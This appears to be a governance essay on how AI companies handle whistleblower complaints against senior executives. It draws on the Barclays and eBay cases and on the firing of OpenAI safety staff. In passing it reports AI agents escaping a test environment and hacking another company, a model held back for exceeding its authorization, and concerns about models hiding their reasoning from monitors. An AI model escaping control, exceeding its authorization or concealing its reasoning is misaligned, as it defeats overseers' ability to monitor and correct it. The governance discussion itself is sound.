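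If the engineer in the failed-test case worked at Anthropic, the first question would be whether the chief executive's statement breached the Responsible Scaling Policy. It probably did if the false result appeared in one of the risk reports the policy requires. If the chief executive instead misdescribed some other test at a board meeting, the complaint might fall under the general misconduct policy. A complaint that the chief executive had harassed someone or committed fraud would also fall under that policy. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing rules cover violations of the law and misleading statements to outsiders about what its AI can do, but this doesn't show who would investigate the chief executive.

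More is known about who receives reports of breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously through a platform run by NAVEX, a complaint-line company. Under the December 2025 version of the policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Complaints about that officer went to Anthropic's president.

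Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2024 an Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that staff who did not trust the Responsible Scaling Officer could report to the board, and that the board's contact for such reports was Daniela Amodei. Another participant pointed out that this would not help someone with a complaint about the chief executive. The employee acknowledged that it could be uncomfortable, said they would email a different director in that case, and promised to suggest adding that option.

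Anthropic has since revised its noncompliance policy, but the changes do not clearly solve this problem. It released the new version to staff in February 2026 and to the public on March 24 (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement mentions more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach, but it does not name who receives the reports or questions.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to give staff more than one possible recipient for a complaint, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

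This last rule lets a complaint bypass the person accused, but only if that person is the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the failed-test case, the engineer is accusing the chief executive, so the minimum requirements guarantee only a choice between that officer and another executive, both of whom presumably work for the chief executive. The rule also calls for a board member rather than an independent director, so an executive who sits on the board would satisfy it. Read literally, it would even allow a chief executive who sits on the board.

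Anthropic's rules for handling reports are stronger than OpenAI's. Anthropic commits to investigate every report promptly and document its findings. Its board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that investigators could not substantiate, so the chief executive's staff cannot keep a complaint from the board by dismissing it. OpenAI's policy makes no such commitment, though SB 53 requires something similar for safety disclosures by covered employees. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. Before then, the directors might wait almost three months to learn of the report, and the commitment does not bar an accused chief executive who is also a director from seeing the update.

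Anthropic also commits to sharing its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. This makes the false statement harder to sustain. Many people besides the engineer could notice if a report listed the failed test as a pass, and if it listed the failure, the directors would have the correct result in writing. The commitment only helps with results that a risk report includes, and the policy promises the trust briefings on risks, not on complaints about executives.

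### What other companies have published

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed less, and had not yet published their whistleblowing policies in January 2026. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found two months earlier. Its second column comes from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The scores come from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and measure whether a company has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors. The highest score the institute gave was 10.

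| Company | What was public in November 2025 | Score for a separate executive channel |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | 10 |
| Anthropic | A summary of its channels for safety concerns | 7 |
| OpenAI | Its full 2024 policy | 5 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a hotline, but not the whistleblower policy that the code refers to | 5 |
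| xAI | A statement that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | 0 |

These scores predate the current policies at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include credit for what companies told the institute privately, which may help explain why Google scored so well without publishing a full policy. A separate channel is only the start of the process, and the same companies scored between 0 and 3 for the quality of their investigations.

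The institute's July 2026 index found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute could not determine which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a model's release without the executives' agreement. An engineer there might reach a sympathetic director without knowing whether that director could act before the launch.

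AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish these policies. *AI Companies*, its open call to the industry, argues that the policies contain no trade secrets and that outsiders cannot judge a system without seeing it. Many of the current and former AI company staff AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their employer's system. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

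AIWI acknowledges that a company can publish a good policy and ignore it, so it also wants companies to release figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to the people who make them. For complaints against senior leaders, the most informative figures would be how many reached independent directors and how quickly. Because there would be few such complaints in any year, a company might have to combine several years of figures to avoid exposing the people involved.

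### What a bypass clause should contain

A clear clause does not have to be long. It could read:

> If a report accuses an officer or director, or describes conduct that points to one, the outside hotline operator must send it to the chair of the audit committee within one business day. Staff who receive such a report any other way must forward it to the chair the same day. Employees may also write directly to the chair, whose contact details appear below, and the company will protect them from retaliation for doing so. The accused person, and anyone who works under that person, may not classify the report, judge its credibility, choose the investigator or receive the findings before the committee does. The committee decides whether to investigate, hires the investigator and takes the findings to the independent directors, who decide the outcome. If the report accuses a committee member,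 the other independent directors take that member's place.

The clause covers conduct that "points to" a leader because frightened employees may avoid naming anyone. The ban on classifying the report prevents the chief executive's staff from relabeling a misconduct complaint as a safety concern. Outside firms already supply the anonymous reporting platforms at OpenAI and Anthropic, so sending these reports to a director should mostly require changing the settings.

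If the chief executive is accused, the second paragraph bars every employee from running the inquiry, so the committee would need its own lawyers and budget. Employees could still hand over records and answer questions, but on the committee's instructions.

Both companies could get much closer to independent investigation by amending their existing policies. OpenAI could require notice to the audit committee whenever someone files a complaint against an officer, and replace "the appropriate manager" with the independent directors in those cases. Anthropic could extend its rule about the Responsible Scaling Officer to every senior executive, and require the board member who receives the complaint to be independent.

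## When security staff report to the accused executive

An audit committee that takes charge of a complaint against the chief executive still needs evidence, and the company's security team controls much of it. Security staff can read message logs and search company laptops and phones. They can preserve records, delete them, or let an automatic deletion schedule run. The methods they use to trace leaked documents can often reveal who wrote an anonymous complaint. They can lock someone out of every account within minutes. Some also work as the chief executive's bodyguards, and may spend more time with the chief executive than any director does.

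A company needs people with these powers, and an inquiry may depend on them. But the accused executive can usually give them orders, directly or through a subordinate. How the board should respond depends on the security team's role in the complaint.

### Investigator, witness, instrument or subject

Security staff act as investigators when they gather the facts of a complaint and judge them. OpenAI, for example, lists two security teams among those that typically lead misconduct cases. If security staff report to the accused executive, nobody can be sure that their judgment is impartial, so someone else should lead the investigation.

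Security staff are witnesses when they hold records or know something relevant. In the failed-test case, the employee who maintains the message logs can explain whether the chief executive opened a particular message. But this employee could leave out a day's messages without the directors finding out. The committee can still use the employee's explanation if it has its own complete copy of the logs.

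An accused executive who oversees the security staff can use them against the complaint, for example by ordering them to find out who wrote it or to search the author's laptop. The staff may have no opinion about the complaint, or not know that it exists. Hiring an outside investigator does not solve this problem, because the staff can still carry out such orders during the investigation. The staff need a rule that lets them refuse such orders.

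Security staff are subjects of the investigation when the complaint accuses them too, perhaps of spying on colleagues or destroying records. They then have their own reasons to hide evidence, and reporting to a director instead of the executive would not remove those reasons, so they have to lose access to the evidence.

### The anonymous letters at Barclays

In June 2016 a director of the British bank Barclays received a letter signed "John Q. Public", from someone claiming to be a long-term shareholder. It criticized the hiring of a senior executive, raised personal matters from that executive's past, and questioned how the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with them at a previous employer. The writer had sent copies to other directors but not to Staley. The bank's compliance department received the letter the same day and opened a whistleblowing case, according to the *Final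 Notice* (2018) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two British regulators that investigated.

Staley had a copy of the first letter within two days, and senior colleagues asked him to respond to it before the board. He also discussed it with two friends outside the bank. On June 24 a second letter with similar concerns arrived in New York, apparently from a group of employees. Staley suspected a campaign by outsiders to discredit the new executive and hurt the bank's recruiting. On June 28 he asked Group Security to identify the author of the first letter. He did not ask about the second because the whistleblowing policy might protect employees. But he thought it likely that the same person had written both, in which case tracing the first letter would also have identified the author of the second.

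The next day the heads of compliance, legal and personnel advised Staley not to try to identify anyone. He accepted this, and Group Security stopped before taking any specific steps. On July 8 Compliance told him by phone that its investigation was not finished, that the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the author in this case. The regulator found that Staley mistakenly took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing matter. Without checking, he told Group Security on July 11 that he had clearance, and it resumed the search.

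A Barclays employee in the United States asked contacts there for help, and they told the employee when and where the postage was bought and how much it cost. Group Security then tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and on August 3 it told Staley that it could not identify the author. He asked whether it could get a reply to the author instead, but it could not.

New York's financial regulator also investigated, because Barclays has a branch there, and gave a harsher account. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) summarizes its order. The bank got a postal inspector's help by describing the letter as "a threat to the bank" and hinting at crime, when it was a complaint about hiring. A few days before the second attempt, the head of the whistleblowing team told Staley that the letters were a whistleblowing matter, and believed he had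 agreed to leave the writers alone. The head of security continued despite direct warnings from the bank's lawyers and personnel chief. In the British account, Group Security stopped when told to and resumed only when Staley claimed to have clearance. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because Compliance did not write its warnings down.

The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Staley had breached his duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. He was the subject of part of the complaint and a key witness, so he should have kept his distance from it. The regulator fined him £321,230, and the Financial Conduct Authority fined him another £321,200 (*Final Notice*, 2018), both after a 30% discount for settling early. He apologized to the board, and the bank took back £500,000 of his bonus. New York fined the bank $15 million (Barclays, 2018) but did not fine Staley.

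Compliance eventually found the letters' allegations unsubstantiated, and the British regulators took no position on the claims about the new executive, but neither point helped Staley. Even an executive who is sure a complaint is false is the wrong person to decide whether to identify its author.

The directors learned of the search only in early 2017, and then commissioned an investigation. KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*, another account of the New York order, reports that they were entitled to ask Staley about the first letter but did not make sure that he then stayed out of the matter. It also reports that his chief of staff attended the meeting where colleagues warned him against the search, yet raised no objection when he tried again, and that the bank's controls did not provide for complaints that implicated senior management.

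### The harassment campaign at eBay

eBay's security staff did far worse things on much vaguer instructions. In August 2019 they set out to silence Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter about online selling had annoyed the company's leaders. They sent the couple live cockroaches, a funeral wreath and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. They threatened Ina Steiner on Twitter, followed David Steiner's car and tried to put a tracking device on it. Seven security employees and contractors pleaded guilty, and Jim Baugh, the security director, received 57 months in prison.

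The role of the senior executives is less clear. eBay admitted the following facts in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which settled criminal charges in 2024. On August 1 the chief executive, Devin Wenig, texted the communications chief, Steve Wymer, about Ina Steiner: "If we are ever going to take her down..now is the time." Wymer passed this on to Baugh. Six days later Baugh asked Wymer whether it would be good enough to "neutralize" her website within two weeks, and Wymer replied, "I want to see ashes." Baugh told a subordinate that he had orders to "find and destroy". According to the prosecutors' *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign*, the company admitted that the campaign arose from communications between senior executives and Baugh.

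Nobody has established that Wenig knew what the security staff were doing. eBay investigated internally with help from an outside law firm, and a special committee of the board oversaw the work. The company announced in 2020 that the investigation had found Wenig's messages inappropriate but had found no evidence that he authorized the acts or knew of them in advance. Fortune's *eBay's former CEO is getting off too easily* (2020) includes Wenig's denial. Prosecutors never charged Wenig, Wymer or Wendy Jones, the senior vice president Baugh reported to. eBay fired Wymer, but let Wenig resign with more than $40 million in severance and praised him publicly.

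In July 2026 eBay and the three executives settled the Steiners' lawsuit for $55.7 million. Wenig's share was $2 million for the couple and $1 million for charity, according to CNA's *EBay, former executives to pay $56 million to settle couple's harassment case*. The settlement does not establish what he knew. eBay's statement on the agreement (2026) acknowledged only an "unprofessional tone" in the three executives' messages.

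The security staff came under investigation after police in the Steiners' town contacted eBay on August 20. Two days later the general counsel announced an internal investigation in an email to several executives, including Wymer and Jones, who had both exchanged hostile messages about Ina Steiner. The next day, Baugh lied to the company's investigators, then asked Wymer for "top cover" in a message from a personal phone, and the two spoke for about ten minutes. Over the following days Baugh's team deleted messages from their phones. An investigator told one of them, David Harville, to preserve his data and hand in his phone. Harville asked the others whether he should wipe it, and much of the data was gone by the time he handed it in.

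Investigators copied Wymer's phones on August 30, eight days after the email, and the August messages with Baugh were missing. The admitted facts do not show who deleted them or when. Prosecutors got the messages anyway, but a board with no power to search other people's phones might not have.

The security staff also invented evidence. During the harassment, Baugh had an analyst write a report that listed the Steiners as threats to eBay and its chief executive, with the instruction to "make it up". He wanted something to show the police if they stopped his team. An outside investigator should therefore check a security team's threat reports before relying on them.

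### A leak inquiry and a complaint in the same week

Suppose that on Monday a news site publishes test results for the unreleased model in the failed-test case, and the chief executive orders the security team to find the source. On Wednesday the engineer writes to the chair of the audit committee, alleging that the chief executive lied to the board about the same test. By Thursday the security team knows that five people, including the engineer, had opened the leaked file, and it wants to search their laptops and messages.

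The engineer may well have leaked the trade secrets, and making a complaint should not protect someone who did. But a search of the laptop could reveal a draft of the complaint, and the security team would then know who had accused its boss. The order came before the complaint, so the complaint did not prompt it. A request from the chief executive on Thursday for the engineer's messages alone would be much more suspicious. The chair should get a copy of Monday's order and compare later requests with it.

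The chair should take over the leak inquiry and have an outside forensic firm examine all five people's data on the same terms. Exempting the engineer from the search would reveal the complaint. Stopping the inquiry might also reveal it, and would let a real leaker escape. Even the chair's takeover could make the chief executive wonder what had changed. The best protection is a standing rule that the chief executive directs no leak inquiry and that an outside firm reads employees' messages in every one, so that nothing done on Thursday would be unusual.

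The forensic firm would hold the data and pass on only what each group needs:

| Records | Security staff looking for the leak | Investigator looking into the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Log of who opened the leaked file | Yes | Only entries that bear on the failed test |
| The five employees' messages and laptops | Only items about the leak, after the firm removes anything about complaints | Only items about the failed test |
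| Hotline records and visits to the hotline's website | No | The complaint itself, but no data that could identify an anonymous author |
| The chief executive's messages about the test | No | Yes |
| Log of searches that security staff have run | No | Yes |

The chief executive should not see any of the employees' data, and should learn the result of the leak inquiry only after the independent directors have reviewed it. An accused executive needs access to their own messages to answer the complaint, and a lawyer can arrange that through the forensic firm.

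If the firm finds that the engineer sent the file to a journalist, the independent directors should decide the punishment and consider whether they would have treated the other four the same way. If SB 53 protects the engineer's complaint, the company may have to answer a similar question in court. If the engineer sent the file only to the Attorney General, the firm should keep that from the security team and ask the committee's lawyers whether the law protects it.

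### How well the safeguards would have worked

An outside forensic copy is an exact duplicate of a device or a set of logs, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. At eBay it would have been most useful before the general counsel's email went out. It could not have recovered everything, because the team used personal phones and WhatsApp, and a company cannot simply seize an employee's own phone. At Barclays it would have preserved a record of the search but not stopped it. At an AI company, a stolen copy could expose valuable secrets. The outside firm can reduce that risk by copying messages and access logs but not model weights, and by keeping the copy on an isolated machine. The firm also needs its own login to the company's systems, because asking the security team for access would warn them.

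Barclays already banned attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers, except when the whistleblowing team had found a report to be both false and malicious. Staley believed the first letter was both, but the decision wasn't his. The policy also covered only employees, which gave him a reason to think a letter from a supposed shareholder fell outside it. Since September 2016, British rules have protected "any person" who raises such a concern, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA and PRA jointly fine Mr James Staley*. An AI company should likewise write its ban to protect anyone who raises a concern, and tell security staff to refuse any order that breaks it. It could allow an exception for threats of violence, but eBay's invented threat report shows why someone outside the security team should have to see the evidence first.

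Technical limits are harder to break than promises. OpenAI has no access to the metadata of anonymous hotline reports, so nobody there can have a subordinate look it up. That limit doesn't help an employee whose work laptop has recorded a visit to the hotline's website.

Requiring a second person to approve searches would probably have stopped the second attempt at Barclays. Group Security accepted the accused executive's word that he had clearance, and a call to Compliance would have shown that he did not. At eBay the rule would not have helped if the second person had come from Baugh's team, where seven people took part in the crimes. The approver has to be outside the accused executive's reporting line, which for a chief executive means a director or the committee's lawyer. The software should block searches that lack this approval and keep a record that security staff cannot edit.

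An automatic switch of reporting line would make the security team answer to the committee chair as soon as a complaint named an executive. Under such a rule, Staley would have had no authority over Barclays' Group Security in this matter when he called on June 28. The switch does reveal to the security team that somebody has complained, so the notice should leave out the complainant's name and the details. The executive may also get the team back after the inquiry and punish staff who helped investigators, so for a year or so afterwards the committee should have to approve any dismissal or pay cut for the staff involved. The switch is the wrong remedy when the security staff are suspects themselves, as at eBay.

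After the Barclays case, regulators required the bank to report every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower in 2018, 2019 and 2020 (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Written Notice*, 2018). The bank also had to report every whistleblowing case against a senior manager or director, including who had overseen the investigation. Barclays also changed the oversight of its security office and hired a law firm to review how the office ran investigations and dealt with the police. The board of an AI company could ask for the same yearly reports without waiting for a regulator to require them.

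### Urgent leaks and conflicting orders

Security staff should be free to stop a leak without waiting for the committee. If someone is copying a model's weights to an outside server, an hour's delay could be disastrous, so staff should block the transfer, suspend the account and preserve the logs at once, then tell the chair. Reading people's messages to find out who was responsible can nearly always wait for approval. Staley's second attempt to find the letter writer lasted more than three weeks, so taking a day to ask permission would not have harmed the bank.

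Suspending an account can also be a way to punish a complainant or cut them off from evidence. The chair should review any suspension within a day. The employee should stay on full pay and lose only the access that creates the danger. A deputy or an outside lawyer should be on call for when the chair can't be reached.

The other objection, a fair one, is that a team with two bosses will get contradictory orders. But Group Security at Barclays already had them. Compliance told it not to trace the author, the chief executive told it to go ahead, and it had no clear rule about whose instruction prevailed.

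A company can set that rule by dividing authority according to subject. The chief executive keeps control of locks, guards and defenses against hackers, while the chair controls anything involving the complaint, its author or the evidence. Doubtful cases go to the chair. eBay's chief ethics officer, a post the company created after the scandal, already reports to two people, the general counsel and the chair of the audit committee.

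Bodyguards are a harder case, because an accused executive may face real threats and still needs protection. They can keep guarding the executive during the inquiry. But if the executive asks them to look into a critic, they should refer the request to the chair, even if the executive calls the critic a threat.

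## When safety staff report to the accused executive

An outside firm can copy and read a security team's logs without the team's help. A safety team is harder to do without, because the directors mostly need its judgment on what a test measured and whether releasing a model broke the company's own rules. Safety staff are also more likely than security staff to have made the complaint, since they are usually the first to notice when an executive misdescribes a risk.

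### Complainant, witness and judge on one team

Suppose that in the failed-test case, the company requires the model to refuse at least 99% of dangerous requests. In the first run it refused 96%. Engineers then added a filter, and the model refused 99.5% in a second run, but the company does not plan to use the filter for every customer. The engineer who complained to the board thinks only the first run counts. A colleague who ran both tests knows when the results went to the chief executive. The head of safety wrote the 99% rule and approved the second run, so the directors would naturally ask that person whether the model passed.

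They are all on the same team and all work for the chief executive. The engineer has risked their career on the claim that the model failed. The head of safety would look careless if the second run proved worthless. Both may be honest, and the directors should hear from both, but neither should decide who is right.

The colleague's testimony and the copied records should show the directors what happened in each run and what the chief executive knew. Whether the second run counts is a separate technical question, which the directors can give to an outside expert who reads the rule and repeats the test. The expert will need access to the model and must be free to speak to anyone on the team.

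That freedom is not standard. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess the safety of its unreleased models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment team and chooses which employees they can speak to. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but one assessor's published terms support the objection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of Apollo Research, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These terms may be tolerable for studying a model, but they would be inadequate for an inquiry into the chief executive, whose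 subordinates could keep the engineer off the interview list.

### Where safety teams have sat

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise it on critical safety decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, led the committee with three other directors, and its members also included the company's chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). A head of safety who wanted to tell the committee that Altman had misdescribed a test would have had to do so in front of him. This example is hypothetical, but it shows a flaw in the committee's design.

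The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and recommended, among other things, that it become independent. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were all directors from outside management. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee can delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's safety concerns. The committee still had four members and could halt releases when Fortune (2025) published an interview with Kolter.

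Kolter still chairs the committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the committee. Few boards have directors who could judge for themselves whether the second run in the failed-test case counted, but this committee probably could with Kolter and Christiano as members.

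The committee's weak point is how it gets information. Under the 2024 reform, the company's leaders brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. It also has "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who picks them or whether they meet the directors alone. In the failed-test case, the leaders would report the false result in their briefing, and the committee would learn the truth only if a representative was willing to contradict the boss. OpenAI did not announce any role for the committee in deciding that person's pay or dismissal, so the arrangement falls short of a second reporting line.

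In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to its researchers. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work had become harder to coordinate because the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Press reports from October still describe Glaese and Jain as in charge of this work.

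The change may well improve everyday safety work. But it makes some complaints harder to handle, because an engineer who thinks researchers are ignoring a bad test result now reports to the same vice president as those researchers. A complaint about that vice president would have to go higher in management, or to the board.

xAI has taken integration further. Its position is that safety is everyone's job and not the job of a separate department. There is something to this, since a separate department can give everyone else an excuse to stop thinking about safety. But if nobody has the specific job of deciding whether a model passed, the directors have nobody obvious to call when they doubt what the chief executive told them. Everyone responsible for safety would also work for the accused.

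### The security memo and the 2024 dismissal

Two disputes at OpenAI show what can happen when safety staff take their concerns to directors or outsiders. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose team worked on keeping future, much more capable AI under human control. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, were fired after an internal investigation into leaks, and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

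Aschenbrenner gave his side that June, around the time AI company employees published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. According to his account, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* covers, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so. When the company fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason. He said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also records this claim.

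OpenAI said that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. No independent party has published a finding on which account is right.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he had a way to bypass management and used it, and the directors received his memo, but he had no protection afterwards. The directors could have provided some by telling managers not to discipline anyone for writing to the board, and by asking to see the evidence of the leak before the company acted on it. If the evidence did justify the dismissal, the directors could have said so with more authority than the managers whose security he had criticized.

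### The dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had disagreed with company leaders about safety, and those leaders' subordinates investigated them. Nobody was investigating an executive, and the public record does not show that any of the three had filed a misconduct complaint against one.

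The disagreement was partly about whether people can still read an AI model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff check it for signs of misbehavior. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes an August proposal by Balesni and others that AI companies agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

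Korbak's work also brought him into contact with Greenblatt. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the incident, and made Korbak the main technical contact for METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

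On September 1 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security investigators called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate, simultaneous meetings. The three deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

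OpenAI said it found that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* notes that the company did not specify what the information was or how they had mishandled it. OpenAI later said that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

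The three say these reasons were a pretext. Each reports hearing a different explanation in person, and none of them got one in writing:

| Employee | Reason the employee reports being given | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
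| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened the email by mistake and reported it at once |

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, and that using Signal was unapproved but not the only reason for the firings. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

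On October 8 the three published a four-page letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that they addressed it to members of OpenAI's board, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to go ahead with its plan to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, quotes their warning that abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized." They also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

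OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They agreed with the letter about keeping models' reasoning readable and about outside assessors, denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. But METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November, on narrower terms than METR had proposed. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't fire the three to get rid of METR, but it doesn't explain the firings.

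Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the firings on October 29. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by November 13. The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" but had not investigated the firings themselves.

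In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Under those laws, a court could decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate without deciding why the company dismissed three employees.

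### Who should judge a dispute like this

OpenAI may have been right to fire them. A company is entitled to protect the designs of its models, and Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what its employees may share with METR. Both sides may also be partly right, if the researchers broke a rule that managers would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

The public has only the word of managers who were party to the disagreement. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI told the Journal that Glaese, who oversees both research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety then told him that the company no longer trusted him. The published accounts do not establish who decided to fire him or whether Glaese had any part in it.

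An independent director with access to the files could settle much of this in a few days. The director would check what OpenAI had authorized Balesni to discuss, and whether managers had talked about removing any of the three before the article appeared. Comparing the three with the other employees the investigators questioned would probably be the most useful check. If others had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the company would need a good explanation.

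The research leaders' public note describes a thorough investigation but does not mention any review by directors. If the letter is right that some directors knew about the researchers' outside contacts, those directors are witnesses, so a review would have to leave the decision to other directors.

The review should be finished before the employee is dismissed. Until then, the company can protect its secrets by suspending the employee's access while still paying them in full. A workable rule would require the safety committee's consent to dismiss any safety employee who had raised a concern about a senior leader in the past year. Some employees might raise a concern just to gain protection, so the committee should have a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, and should approve any dismissal that rests on solid evidence and matches how the company has treated others.

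Such a rule would matter even more in the failed-test case, because the chief executive would have a personal reason to want the engineer gone. If the company fired the engineer for a real but minor breach, the directors would lose access to their best witness, and the rest of the safety team would expect the same treatment if they spoke up.

### Three ways to arrange the reporting line

Companies can leave safety staff under the chief executive, have them also report to a board committee, or have a separate team of internal auditors check their work for the board. Companies can also combine these designs.

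| Design | Who can dismiss the people who check safety claims | How the board learns of a false test result | How an accused chief executive could still interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff under the chief executive | The chief executive | A safety employee takes the risk of telling a director | By firing, moving or overruling them |
| Second reporting line to a board committee | The chief executive, with the committee's consent | The head of safety tells the committee in private | By keeping information from the head of safety |
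| Internal audit team under the board | The board | Auditors compare the board's slides with the test records | By delaying access or winning the auditors over |

Leaving safety staff under the chief executive is the simplest design, and it works as long as the chief executive wants to hear bad news. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Jain explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. Safety staff inside management can apparently help stop a launch. But OpenAI made this decision openly and its leaders stood behind it, which is very different from a chief executive hiding the result.

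With a second reporting line, the head of safety would still work for the chief executive day to day but would also answer to the committee. For this to work, the head would need regular meetings with the directors without any other executive present, and the committee would have to approve the head's appointment, pay and dismissal. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the authority to delay a launch and members who understand the subject, so it would need only these additions. Any member of the safety team should also be able to ask the committee for a private meeting, because the head might side with the chief executive. In the failed-test case, for example, the head approved the disputed second run.

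Even with a second line, the safety team is not neutral, because it wrote the tests and will tend to defend them. Internal auditors do not have that stake, because they check other people's work and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in 2024 that developers of the most advanced AI set up an internal audit team. In his proposal, the auditors give the board a more accurate picture of how well the company manages risk than management alone would. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, so the engineer in the failed-test case could go to them.

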